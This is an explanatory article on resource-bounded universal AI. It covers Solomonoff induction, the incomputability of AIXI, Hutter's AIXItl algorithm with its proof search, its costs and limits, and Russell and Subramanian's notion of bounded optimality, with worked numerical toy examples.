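# Resource-bounded universal AI: AIXItl, Hutter's fastest and shortest algorithm, and the provability-based alternative

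## Solomonoff induction, AIXI and why neither can be computed

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how a learner should predict and act when it knows nothing in advance about its surroundings except that some computer program could generate them. Ray Solomonoff published the theory's account of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction, in 1964. Marcus Hutter extended it to action in 2000 with an agent called AIXI. Both define an ideal that no computer can carry out, whatever its speed or memory. Researchers in resource-bounded universal AI look for algorithms that keep part of the ideal under limits on running time, program length or the length of mathematical proofs. The main proposals are two algorithms by Hutter and a predictor by Jörg Zimmermann and Armin Cremers that has a time limit based on what a system of axioms can prove.

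### Programs and their lengths

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape of unlimited length. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine as input. Here, U is a fixed universal Turing machine, and a program is a finite string of bits that U reads and runs.

By convention, no valid program is the beginning of another, so U needs no marker for the end of a program. If a fair coin toss sets each bit of the input tape, the chance that the tape starts with a given program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). The tape can start with at most one valid program, so these chances add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as weights, and a program one bit longer gets half the weight.

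The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes the universal machine U print x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Replacing U with another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program for one machine runs on the other once a fixed piece of translating code is added in front. The constant is the same for all strings, though it can be large.

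### The universal mixture

Solomonoff's idea was to predict with all programs at once. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the probability of seeing data that begin with x as

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

This is the universal mixture. It equals the probability that U's output starts with x when coin tosses fill its input tape. Given x, the mixture assigns the next bit b the probability ξ(b | x) = ξ(xb) / ξ(x).

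In a toy case, the data so far are 010101 and only three programs reproduce them. Program A is 3 bits long and prints 0 next. Programs B and C are 5 and 8 bits long, and both print 1 next. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256, or 32, 8 and 1 parts in 256, for a total of 41 parts. The predicted probability is therefore 32/41 (about 78%) for a 0 and 9/41 (about 22%) for a 1. If the next bit is 1, program A is eliminated and B holds 8/9 of the remaining weight. In the real mixture, infinitely many programs fit any data, but the arithmetic is the same.

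Some programs print x and then stop, or run on forever without printing another bit. If program C were one of these, the toy prediction would be 32/41 for a 0 and 8/41 for a 1, with 1/41 missing. The probabilities that ξ assigns to the next bit therefore add up to less than 1, and mathematicians call such a distribution a semimeasure. Dividing by the total makes them add up to 1, but Hutter (2003) points out in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* that this makes the prediction less computable.

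Up to a constant factor, ξ is also a weighted average of all the probability distributions ν that a program can approximate from below, with weights 2^(−K(ν)). So for each ν, ξ(x) is at least a fixed fraction of ν(x) for every x. Most proofs about Solomonoff induction depend on this inequality.

### What the error bound guarantees

Suppose the data are an infinite sequence x₁x₂x₃… that some program prints, and let K be the length of the shortest such program. Hutter derives

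Σₜ (1 − ξ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K ≈ 0.35 K.

Each term in the sum measures how far the predicted probability of the correct bit fell short of 1. The proof uses the fact that (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a for any a between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most −½ times the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. The product of those probabilities is ξ of the whole sequence (or slightly more), and ξ of the whole sequence is at least 2^(−K) because the shortest program alone contributes that much.

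If a guess is wrong, the correct bit had probability ½ or less, which adds at least ¼ to the sum. So there can be at most 2 ln 2 · K, or about 1.4 K, wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives this bound. A direct count lowers it to K, because every wrong guess at least halves the value of ξ for the sequence so far, and that value can never drop below 2^(−K). For a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, there can be at most 1,000 wrong guesses in total.

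For data from a computable random source, such as a biased coin, a similar bound holds on average. If a forecaster who knows the source makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a term of order √E.

The bound limits the number of errors but not when the last one occurs. Leike notes that convergence is slower than any computable function, meaning that the remaining doubt infinitely often exceeds any given computable rate that shrinks to zero. This happens at time steps that have very short descriptions, such as a tower of powers of two, because a short program can copy the true sequence up to that step and then deviate. K itself is also unknown because no algorithm computes it, although any known program for the sequence gives an upper limit. The constant that comes with the choice of U can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every machine.

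The bound also does not apply when a computable rule predicts only some of the bits. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule, so no program generates the whole sequence. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, cites a result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that ξ can fail to learn even this simple pattern, whereas the version rescaled to sum to 1 learns all computable partial patterns of this kind.

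### AIXI: from prediction to action

An agent works in cycles. In cycle k it performs an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₖ. A candidate environment is now a program that reads actions and prints percepts, and ξ becomes the total weight of the environments that would have produced the observed percepts in response to the actions taken. AIXI is the agent that picks

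aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | history, aₖ…aₘ).

Here max(a) is the largest value over all possible actions, argmax(a) is the action that attains it, and Σ(e) is a sum over all possible percepts. The horizon m is the last cycle that counts.

The formula is easiest to read from the end. For the last cycle, the agent computes the average reward of each action, weighted by ξ, and picks the best action. For the cycle before, it averages over the percepts that might follow each action, assuming it will respond to each percept in the best way, and again picks the best action. It repeats this back to the present cycle. Maximising over actions has to alternate with averaging over percepts because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action.

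For example, suppose the three programs from before are environments A, B and C, with weights 32/41, 8/41 and 1/41. In A, moving left earns a reward of 1 and moving right earns nothing. In B and C, moving left earns nothing and moving right earns 5. With one cycle to go, the expected reward is 32/41, or about 0.78, for moving left and 45/41, or about 1.10, for moving right. AIXI therefore moves right, even though moving left earns more in A, the most likely environment.

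With two cycles left, the agent also learns from the first reward whether A is the true environment. It moves right first, then moves right again if it received 5, or switches to left and earns 1 if it received nothing. Its average total is 122/41, or about 2.98, while the best plan that fixes both moves in advance, moving right both times, averages only 2.20. The difference is the value of information, and AIXI's rule accounts for it without a separate instruction to explore.

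A long horizon matters for the same reason. In Hutter's chess example, the agent is rewarded only for winning the game, so it would play very badly if it maximised just the next reward.

The case for AIXI as an ideal of action is much weaker than the case for Solomonoff induction as an ideal of prediction, and the bounded versions of AIXI inherit this weakness along with AIXI's definition. Hutter claimed that AIXI is universally optimal, but as something he expected to hold. He also showed that nothing like the error bound for prediction can hold for an agent that acts, because an agent, unlike a predictor, may do something it can never undo. Leike later proved that an unlucky choice of U can make AIXI misbehave drastically. He also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, although Pareto optimality was one of the criteria Hutter had used to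 single AIXI out.

### How close a computer can get

We can try to compute ξ(x) by running the first program for one step, then the first two programs for a step each, then the first three, and so on, so that every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Whenever a program has printed x, we add its weight to a total. The total never decreases, and it converges to ξ(x).

At any moment, some programs are still running and have not printed all of x. No procedure can tell in every case which of them will eventually print the rest. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The sum may be nearly complete, or a very short but very slow program may be about to add a large weight to it, so there is no general way to know when to stop.

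In computability theory, a quantity is computable if some program takes any desired accuracy as input, halts, and returns a value that accurate. It is approximable from below if a program can print increasing lower bounds that converge to it, without indicating how far off they are. It is computable in the limit if a program can print guesses that converge to it but may move up and down on the way. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares this last case to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any point to get a provisional answer, but without learning how good that answer is.

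The mixture ξ(x) can be approximated from below, but Leike and Hutter proved that the prediction ξ(b | x) cannot. It is computable only in the limit. The prediction is a ratio of two numbers whose estimates rise as the computation runs, and a rise in the denominator lowers it. In the toy example, suppose that the 3-bit program A takes a year to print the data while B and C take a second. For a year, the computed probability that the next bit is 1 is 100%. When A finishes, the probability of a 0 jumps to 78%, a change that can't be foreseen from the earlier values.

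AIXI inherits this problem and has others, which *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) analyzes. One arises when two actions have exactly the same value. The guesses for both converge to the same number, but which guess is higher may keep changing forever, so the choice of action may never settle. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within some small ε of the best avoids this.

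Another problem is that Hutter originally defined value over an infinite future as a limit of ever longer horizons. That definition counts only the environments that keep producing percepts forever, and no anytime algorithm can identify those. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a definition that builds up value one cycle at a time. With both changes, AIXI becomes computable in the limit. The table uses their definition of value.

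| Quantity | Computable? | What a computer can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity K(x) | No | Falling upper bounds |
| Universal mixture ξ(x) | No | Rising lower bounds |
| Prediction ξ(b \| x), rescaled or not | No | Guesses that converge |
| AIXI's action to within ε of the best value | Not for at least one choice of U | Guesses that converge |
| AIXI's exact action | Not for any U | The known method needs answers to the halting problem |
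| An action within ε of the best in a known, computable environment | Yes | The action itself |

The last row shows that AIXI is incomputable because of the mixture over all environments. When the environment is known and computable, the alternating maxima and averages are a long but finite calculation.

### Every computable predictor fails somewhere

The slow programs suggest that ξ is not computable, but they do not prove it, since a sum can be computable even when nobody can tell which terms belong to it. The proof comes from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the proof in a few lines.

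For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence z that it never learns. Each bit of z is 0 if the predictor gives a probability above ½ that the next bit is 1, and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore gives every bit of z a probability of at most ½. A program can compute z by running the predictor's code and applying this rule at each step. If the probabilities can only be closely approximated, the argument still holds when each bit is the one that looks less likely.

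If ξ were computable, we could compute a sequence z by always choosing the next bit to which ξ assigns the lower probability. Each bit would at least halve the value, so ξ(z₁…zₜ) would be at most 2^(−t). But z would have a program of some length K, so ξ(z₁…zₜ) would also be at least 2^(−K). These bounds contradict each other once t exceeds K, so ξ is not computable. The same reasoning applies to any substitute for ξ. Hutter states the general result that no computable distribution, defective or not, stays above a fixed fraction of every computable one. Shane Legg later added that any predictor able to learn all sequences up to a high complexity must itself be highly complex.

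No algorithm can list exactly the programs that halt on every input, which are said to compute total functions. An average over only these programs therefore exists as a mathematical object, but restricting the average in this way does not make it computable. Given a complete list f₁, f₂, f₃… of the total computable functions on the whole numbers, one could compute g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, which is total and computable but differs from every function on the list. The modern form of Solomonoff induction, which Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970, also includes programs that never halt on some inputs, because an algorithm can list all programs without determining which ones halt. This larger class contains its own universal mixture, but the predictions derived from the mixture fall outside the class because, as shown earlier, they are ratios of two numbers approximated from below.

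More powerful machines do not solve the problem. If a computer has an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about halting, it can compute the predictions of ξ, but the same construction then defeats every predictor that uses the oracle. Kusum describes an oracle that avoids this because it may answer at random in exactly the cases where a definite answer would produce the contradiction. An ordinary computer can at most approximate such an oracle in the limit.

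Leike's proof for AIXI uses an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so it would have some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI, following its own policy, would receive no reward and learn to expect none, until its expected reward fell below w. But deviating would have an expected value of at least w (on a scale where the maximum is 1), so AIXI would have to deviate, which is a contradiction. AIXI is therefore not computable for any choice of U.

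### What remains of the claim to universality

Sterkenburg doubts two claims that advocates of Solomonoff induction often make: that it solves the problem of induction, and that it is a standard practical methods should approximate. A universal predictor ought to learn every computable pattern and to be usable, which requires it to be computable. Putnam's argument shows that no predictor meets both conditions. Solomonoff induction meets the first and comes near to the second, but Sterkenburg argues that if computability is a requirement, no universal prediction method exists.

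Computability in the limit does not solve the problem either. Anyone who wants a prediction must at some point stop the approximation and use the current guess. If a computable rule fixes the stopping point, the result is a computable predictor, which fails on Putnam's sequence. If no computable rule does, the method remains uncomputable. Leike and Hutter view computability in the limit more favourably, as the minimum requirement for a useful ideal, because nothing above that level can be approximated on an ordinary computer. That is a reasonable test for excluding definitions, but passing it does not show that a definition is useful in practice.

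Sterkenburg goes further in objecting to Solomonoff induction as a gold standard. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation of it under some choice of universal machine and finite limits, so calling a method an approximation tells us very little. The preference for short programs also matters less than people claim, because the convergence proof needs only that every candidate has some positive weight, and many other ways of assigning weights meet that condition. Sterkenburg recommends asking which assumptions a learning method builds in and what kind of data they suit.

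This objection seems right in that we shouldn't credit a bounded method merely for becoming Solomonoff induction or AIXI as its limits go to infinity. But it does not apply to a theorem that states, for given limits, which sequences or environments a method handles and how much computation it needs. Whether the bounded methods have such theorems, and how strong they are, is a separate question from whether the ideal is universal.

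A computable method must restrict the programs it considers or the environments it can learn. It can exclude programs that exceed a certain length, run too slowly, or for which no proof of good behaviour is found. AIXItl, Hutter's bounded agent, applies all three restrictions. Alternatively, a method can be designed to learn only a narrow class of environments.

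## AIXItl: Hutter's agent with limits on time and program length

AIXItl is an algorithm that chooses actions by running many policies side by side. A policy here is a program that reads the history of actions and percepts and outputs the next action and an estimate of future reward. In each cycle, AIXItl performs the action of the policy with the highest estimate. It runs only policies for which it has found a mathematical proof that their estimates are never too high. The letters t and l stand for its two main limits. Each policy gets at most t computing steps per cycle and can be at most l bits long. Hutter first described the algorithm in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and later revised the description in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

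Hutter assumes, as most AI research does, that some program of reasonable length can act intelligently in a reasonable number of steps per cycle. Ideally, an agent using t steps per cycle would be at least as intelligent as every other agent using t steps. Hutter doubts that such an agent exists, by analogy with computable probability distributions, none of which covers all the others. The realistic aim is an agent that matches all the t-step agents but needs c · t steps, for some constant c. In AIXItl, c is 2^l.

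### Limiting the environments

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep its definition and shorten the list of environments. Hutter tries this first and then sets it aside. The time-limited mixture is

ξ_tl(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) · ρ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ), summed over all ρ with ℓ(ρ) ≤ l and t(ρ) ≤ t.

Each ρ is a program of length ℓ(ρ) and running time t(ρ) that computes the probability of the percepts e₁…eₙ when the agent performs the actions a₁…aₙ. As the limits on length and running time grow, ξ_tl approaches the universal mixture ξ.

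In the earlier toy example, limits of 6 bits and one minute exclude program A, which takes a year to run, and program C, which is 8 bits long. Only B remains, so the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 rises from 22% to 100%.

Hutter thinks that many useful problems fit within such limits. If the task is to find the minimum of a function, the environment only has to evaluate the function, which is often quick. Many classification problems are also simple enough. Games are harder because the environment is an opponent whose play may take a lot of computing to predict, although opponents have limits too. Some environments, such as the chemistry of large biological molecules, are hard to compute.

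The cost of this approach comes mostly from planning. Suppose there are Nₐ possible actions and Nₑ possible percepts, and the agent looks h cycles ahead. There are (Nₐ · Nₑ)^h possible sequences of actions and percepts, and the agent has to evaluate the mixture for all of them. Hutter puts the total at the order of

(Nₐ · Nₑ)^h · 2^l · t steps per cycle.

With two actions, two percepts and a horizon of ten cycles, there are about a million sequences. For l = 20 and t = 10^6, the agent would need about 10^18 steps to choose a single action.

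An agent that already knows its environment and plans by brute force needs at least (Nₐ · Nₑ)^h · t steps, so not knowing the environment multiplies the number of steps by 2^l. Hutter expects the agent with the time-limited mixture to do better than any of these brute-force planners, but that is a low standard. In chess, such a planner examines every sequence of moves up to some depth. With around 30 legal moves in each position, looking only three turns ahead for each player means examining about 730 million sequences. A brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit therefore plays very badly, so Hutter calls the agent practically useless even if the factor 2^l is ignored.

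*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, likewise notes that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems. Progress in chess came from programs that search selectively.

The problem does not arise for prediction. A predictor of bits looks only one step ahead, so choosing its output takes about as long as running the environment program. The agent with the time-limited mixture competes with every predictor of at most l bits and about t/2 steps, provided the predictor starts its calculation afresh in each cycle. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, therefore accepts time-limited versions of ξ for prediction and rejects them for agents. Hutter suspects that every AI system of practical interest reuses work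 from earlier cycles, so the condition about starting afresh matters even for prediction.

### Limiting the policies

AIXItl compares policies directly instead of planning through a list of environments. If a good chess program of at most l bits exists, it is one of these policies, and AIXItl does not need a description of how it chooses its moves. There are roughly 2^l programs of at most l bits, so an algorithm can run them all in each cycle and pick the best output. Hutter compares this idea to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually types Shakespeare. The difficult part is recognising which output is best.

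Ideally, AIXItl would rank the policies by their expected reward under the universal mixture:

V(p | history) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · (rₖ + … + rₘ), summed over all environments q that fit the history.

Here rₖ to rₘ are the rewards that policy p would receive in environment q from the current cycle k up to the horizon m. The sum covers environments of every length and speed. Hutter does not divide it by the total weight of the environments. Dividing would not change the ranking of policies, and without the division a program can approximate the best achievable value from below.

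No program can compute V exactly, so AIXItl gets its figures from the policies. In cycle k, each policy outputs an action aₖ and a number wₖ, its claimed reward. This creates an obvious problem: a useless policy that always outputs an enormous number would win every time. Hutter therefore requires that a policy never overrate itself. The condition is called valid approximation, or VA(p):

VA(p): for every cycle k and every possible history, wₖ ≤ V(p | history).

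VA(p) only prevents a policy from claiming more than it would earn, so a policy may claim far less. One that always claims 0 satisfies the condition automatically, because Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative. Katayama (2018) observes in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* that AIXI itself does not need this assumption and that Hutter makes it only for AIXItl.

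Useful claims can also satisfy the condition. Suppose a policy runs a few environments that fit the history, multiplies the reward it would get in each by that environment's weight, and outputs the total as its claim. The environments it left out can only add to its expected reward, so the claim is never too high, and there is a short proof of this from the policy's code. Hutter describes a series of such policies. The policy pᵢ runs the endless approximation of the best possible value for i steps, then outputs its current estimate and the corresponding action. As i increases, these claims approach the best possible value, although some cycles need a much larger i than others.

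A policy can also search in each cycle for a proof that its current claim is justified, and claim 0 if it finds none. To prove VA(p) for such a policy, one only has to show that its code contains this check.

AIXItl searches for a proof of VA(p) in a fixed axiom system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It needs a proof because VA(p) covers infinitely many cycles and histories, so testing the policy cannot establish it. A formal proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. A third limit, l_P, is the maximum length of a proof in bits.

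### The algorithm in nine steps

Hutter gives the algorithm as follows, with the first three steps as preparation.

1. Write out every binary string of length l_P and check whether it encodes a proof of VA(p) for some program p. Keep each p for which it does.
2. Discard every p longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining p. If p does not finish within t steps in some cycle, stop it, set its claim for that cycle to 0 and fill in an arbitrary action.
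4. Start the first cycle, k = 1.
5. Give each policy the history so far and let it compute its claim wₖ and its action aₖ, continuing from its work in the previous cycle.
6. Find the policy with the highest claim.
7. Perform that policy's action.
8. Receive the next percept from the environment.
9. Add 1 to k and return to step 5.

The history in step 5 includes the actions that AIXItl performed, which may differ from the ones a given policy suggested. Hutter does not remove a policy for having suggested different actions, because it may turn out to be the best one later.

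To illustrate one cycle, we can reuse environments A, B and C from the earlier example, which have weights 32/256, 8/256 and 1/256. Moving left earns a reward of 1 only in A, and moving right earns a reward of 5 only in B and C. Suppose only one cycle remains, no other environment fits the history, and there are three policies, F, G and H.

| Policy | Action | Claimed reward | Expected reward under ξ | Proof of VA(p) |
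|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Left | 32/256 | 32/256 | Yes |
| G | Right | 40/256 | 45/256 | Yes |
| H | Left | 256/256 | 32/256 | None |

Policy F runs environment A, finds a reward of 1 for moving left, and multiplies that reward by A's weight. Policy G runs environment B and finds a reward of 5 for moving right. It has no time to run C, so its claim is a little too low. Policy H claims a reward of 1 whatever happens. This claim is false, so the axiom system contains no proof of it, provided the system proves only true statements. AIXItl therefore discards H in step 1. If AIXItl kept H, it would move left.

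In step 5, AIXItl runs F and G. In step 6 it finds that G has the higher claim, and in step 7 it moves right, as AIXI would. But if G needs slightly more than t steps to run environment B, the timer stops G and sets its claim to 0, so AIXItl copies F and moves left. Its expected reward falls from 45/256 to 32/256.

### What Hutter proved and what it costs

To state the theorem, Hutter defines an ordering of policies. A policy p is *effectively more or equally intelligent* than a policy p′ if, in every cycle and after every possible history, p's claimed reward is at least as high as that of p′. The ordering is partial because the claimed reward of p may be higher after some histories and that of p′ after others.

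The theorem says that AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than every policy p that meets three conditions:

- p is at most l bits long.
- p needs at most t steps per cycle.
- VA(p) has a proof of at most l_P bits.

The proof takes one line. Such a p gets through steps 1 to 3 unchanged, so its claim is among those that AIXItl compares in step 6, and the highest of several numbers is at least as large as each of them. Hutter also works out three costs:

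- Setup takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, because there are 2^(l_P) strings and checking each one takes about l_P² steps.
- Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps.
- The length of AIXItl's own program grows only with the logarithm of l · t · l_P, because the program consists of fixed code plus the three limits.

For l = 20 and t = 10^6, there are about a million policies with a million steps each, so a cycle takes about 10^12 steps, or about 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. With l_P = 200, the setup takes 40,000 · 2^200 steps, or about 6 × 10^64. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need more than 10^29 times the present age of the universe to finish it. AIXItl would have to act for about 6 × 10^52 cycles before it had used as many steps for acting as for the setup.

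These limits are also very small. Twenty bits are less than three characters of ordinary text. A one-kilobyte program has about 8,000 bits, and 2^8000 has more than 2,400 digits. Two hundred bits are probably far too few for any useful proof, since its last line must contain VA(p) in full, including a definition of the universal machine and the program p. Hutter expects l_P to be much larger than l and concedes that the setup time limits the practical meaning of the bound. The summary of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the computation time as t · 2^l, which is the time per cycle without the setup.

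Hutter uses encryption to illustrate how long these computations take. In the RSA system, anyone who can find the two prime factors of a public number can read the messages. The rule for doing so is short, so AIXI can learn it from very little data. The difficulty is the computing time, which AIXI's definition ignores. Hutter writes that AIXItl could also find the factors once and for all with enough setup time, but that no practical amount would be enough.

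Choosing l and t carefully does not help much. Adding one bit to the policy length limit l doubles the computation per cycle, as does doubling the time limit t. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives an example where these two resources trade off exactly. A procedure must find a particular n-bit string by testing one candidate at a time. If it receives the first λ bits as a hint, it needs 2^(n−λ) tests in the worst case, so each extra bit halves that number. A policy could store part of such an answer or search for it. If AIXItl needed a policy for this task, its computation per cycle would be 2^λ · 2^(n−λ) = 2^n for every λ, apart from fixed overheads.

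Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI in general need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains in intelligence. The web page for Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* presents AIXItl as part of a preliminary theory and describes the factor 2^l as too large for direct use.

### A common confusion

In AIXItl, the limits on time and length apply to policies, and the value of a policy depends on all environments. Many descriptions instead say that AIXItl is AIXI with only short and fast environments. Katayama, for example, writes that AIXItl limits the description length of the environment, and that its timeout deals with environment programs that never halt. This describes the time-limited mixture, which Hutter rejected for agents.

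| | Agent with the time-limited mixture | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| What l and t limit | Environments | Policies |
| Environments that count towards expected reward | Those within l and t | All environments in ξ |
| How it chooses an action | Brute-force planning up to the horizon | Copies the policy with the highest claim |
| Steps per cycle | (Nₐ · Nₑ)^h · 2^l · t | 2^l · t |
| Proofs it needs | None | A proof of VA(p) for each policy |
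| Order of the setup cost | No proof search | l_P² · 2^(l_P) |

The difference shows in environments that have a short but slow program. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the percepts in 10^9 steps each, and a 300-bit program generates the same percepts in 10^5 steps each. With l = 400 and t = 10^6, the time-limited mixture excludes the short program and includes the long one, with weight 2^(−300). The full mixture also includes the short program, whose weight of 2^(−100) is 2^200 times the long program's.

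A policy in AIXItl can use the short program's larger weight without running that program. It runs the fast program to find out which action earns a reward. If the axiom system can prove that both programs produce the same percepts, the policy may count the reward with the short program's weight. Hutter uses programs for the digits of π to illustrate that a proof can establish a high lower bound on expected reward even when the programs that contribute most to it are too slow to run.

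AIXItl has the corresponding weakness that an environment's weight in ξ, even if large, does not help it when no policy within the limits can respond well to that environment or prove anything about it. The time-limited mixture would at least include every environment within l and t without requiring a proof.

### Claimed and actual reward

In the abstract of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls AIXItl effectively more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits. "Effectively" matters here because the theorem compares the rewards that policies claim, not the rewards they would get. In the example, suppose policy G still moves right but claims only 20/256. AIXItl then copies F, which claims 32/256, and moves left. By the theorem, AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as G, even though its expected reward is 32/256 and G's is 45/256.

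Hutter accepts that AIXItl is superior only to policies that justify their actions with high claims. A policy might act very well but take unreasonably long to show it. Hutter argues, however, that beyond a certain level of complexity, no policy produces good actions by a process entirely separate from some kind of justification. This is plausible for a chess program, which usually estimates how good a position is before it moves. But AIXItl needs a different kind of justification, a lower bound on expected reward over all computable environments. Hutter concedes that a policy's own reasons may not translate into such a bound within a reasonable time. Some policies also never overrate themselves, but no proof of this exists, or the shortest proof is longer than l_P.

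The theorem also compares AIXItl with policies that use far less time. Each policy has t steps per cycle, while AIXItl has about 2^l times as many. A single 20-bit policy with 10^12 steps per cycle could therefore do much better than AIXItl with l = 20 and t = 10^6 without contradicting the theorem, although both use about the same amount of computing.

Hutter treats the factor 2^l as a known drawback of all methods that run every program and pick a winner. He was more hopeful in the December 2000 paper, where he pointed out that Levin search has the same factor. Leonid Levin's method runs all programs in parallel, giving shorter ones more time, until one produces an answer that passes a check. Other researchers had applied it successfully to a variety of problems, so Hutter thought that a direct implementation of AIXItl might also work in toy environments. His comparison leaves out that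 Levin search is useful for problems where answers can be checked quickly, while AIXItl has to search through proofs before it can rely on any claim. This search takes up by far the largest share of AIXItl's computation.

Hutter suggested that heuristic search, genetic algorithms or better theorem provers could replace the blind enumeration of programs and proofs. He thought that removing the factor 2^l without giving up universality would probably be very difficult, though a footnote in the later version refers to his fastest and shortest algorithm as a theoretical solution.

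### Switching between policies

AIXItl may copy a different policy in every cycle, so a policy often has to continue what another one started. Hutter sees a risk that one policy will steer the environment into a situation that only that policy can handle well. For example, it is usually hard to take over another player's chess game halfway through, but replacing the player between games causes no trouble. Hutter answers that switching should be harmless when the environment consists of independent episodes, and perhaps also when the episodes are only loosely connected.

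Within an episode, the problem is more serious than the chess example suggests. VA(p) prevents claims that are too high, but it does not require a policy to maintain its claim from one cycle to the next. Suppose a policy starts a plan in cycle 5 that will pay off in cycle 10, and correctly claims a high reward. In cycle 6 it exceeds its time limit, so step 3 sets its claim to 0. AIXItl now copies another policy, which has a small claim and may abandon the plan.

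The claim in cycle 5 was correct for a policy that carries out its own plan and has as much time as it needs, because VA(p) is proved for such a policy. AIXItl does not guarantee either condition, so its expected reward can be lower than the claim it acts on. The theorem does not exclude this, because it only establishes whose claim is highest.

More broadly, Hutter defends AIXItl as turning the problem of AI into a purely computational one. He says that if some program of length l and time t outperforms humans, AIXItl will too, apart from a very large constant factor in computing time. This does not follow from the theorem alone. The program would also need to make high claims that have proofs of at most l_P bits, and switching to other policies must not spoil its plans. Hutter compares AIXItl's procedure with one part of human thinking, in which a person considers several reactions, estimates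 the consequences of each and chooses the best. On this view, AIXItl is inferior to human thought only in the time it needs, because it must prove its estimates rigorously and finds the proofs by exhaustive search.

### Whether the proof search is needed

Leike calls AIXItl needlessly complicated. To get a computable agent, one can stop Leike and Hutter's anytime algorithm for AIXI after a fixed number of steps and use its current answer. As the number of steps grows, the action converges to one whose value is within ε of AIXI's best value. Leike points out that AIXItl lacks this property.

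Hutter's claims about convergence became weaker over time. In December 2000, Hutter wrote that AIXItl converges to the behaviour of AIXI as t and l go to infinity. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter also requires the limit on proof length to go to infinity, and expects convergence only "in some sense". Leike proved that for some choices of the universal machine, AIXItl verifies no policy, whatever its limits, so convergence cannot hold for every universal machine.

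Unlike the anytime algorithm, AIXItl provides a guarantee for fixed limits, though only about claims. The two methods are closely related, because Hutter's policies pᵢ approximate AIXI and stop after i steps. If pᵢ fits within the limits and VA(pᵢ) has a short enough proof, AIXItl runs it along with the others and never acts on a claim lower than pᵢ's. AIXItl's extra computation is only worthwhile if the search also finds policies with much higher provable rewards than pᵢ in the same time. Hutter gives reasons to think that such policies exist, including the example of π, but no theorem about how much better they are.

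### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had already proposed a stricter standard for agents with limited computing power. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. For a machine M and a set of environments E with known probabilities, the bounded-optimal program is

p_opt = argmax(p) V(p, M, E), over all programs p that M can run.

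Here V is the average result that p achieves when M runs it, including the effects of any delay. Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable behaviour, where some program eventually produces the right actions, from feasible behaviour, where a program produces them in time on a given machine. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would pick the best move in each position, but it would lose every game by running out of time.

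In one example, an agent can use three procedures for making a decision, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers with a quality of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within the first 10 seconds, and the agent gets nothing if it has no answer by then. The 7-second procedure finishes in time with a probability of 0.3, so on its own it has an average value of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes with a probability of 0.5 and has an average value of 0.25, so it is the better choice even though its answers are worse. On a machine twice as fast, these averages rise to 0.455 and 0.375 and the order reverses, so the best program depends on the machine.

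In a more realistic case, Russell and Subramanian considered a machine that reads postcodes with neural networks and has to finish each letter before the next one arrives. They calculated that when about six letters arrive per minute, the best sequence of networks does about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The result depends on assumptions about how accuracy improves with time and how the letters arrive.

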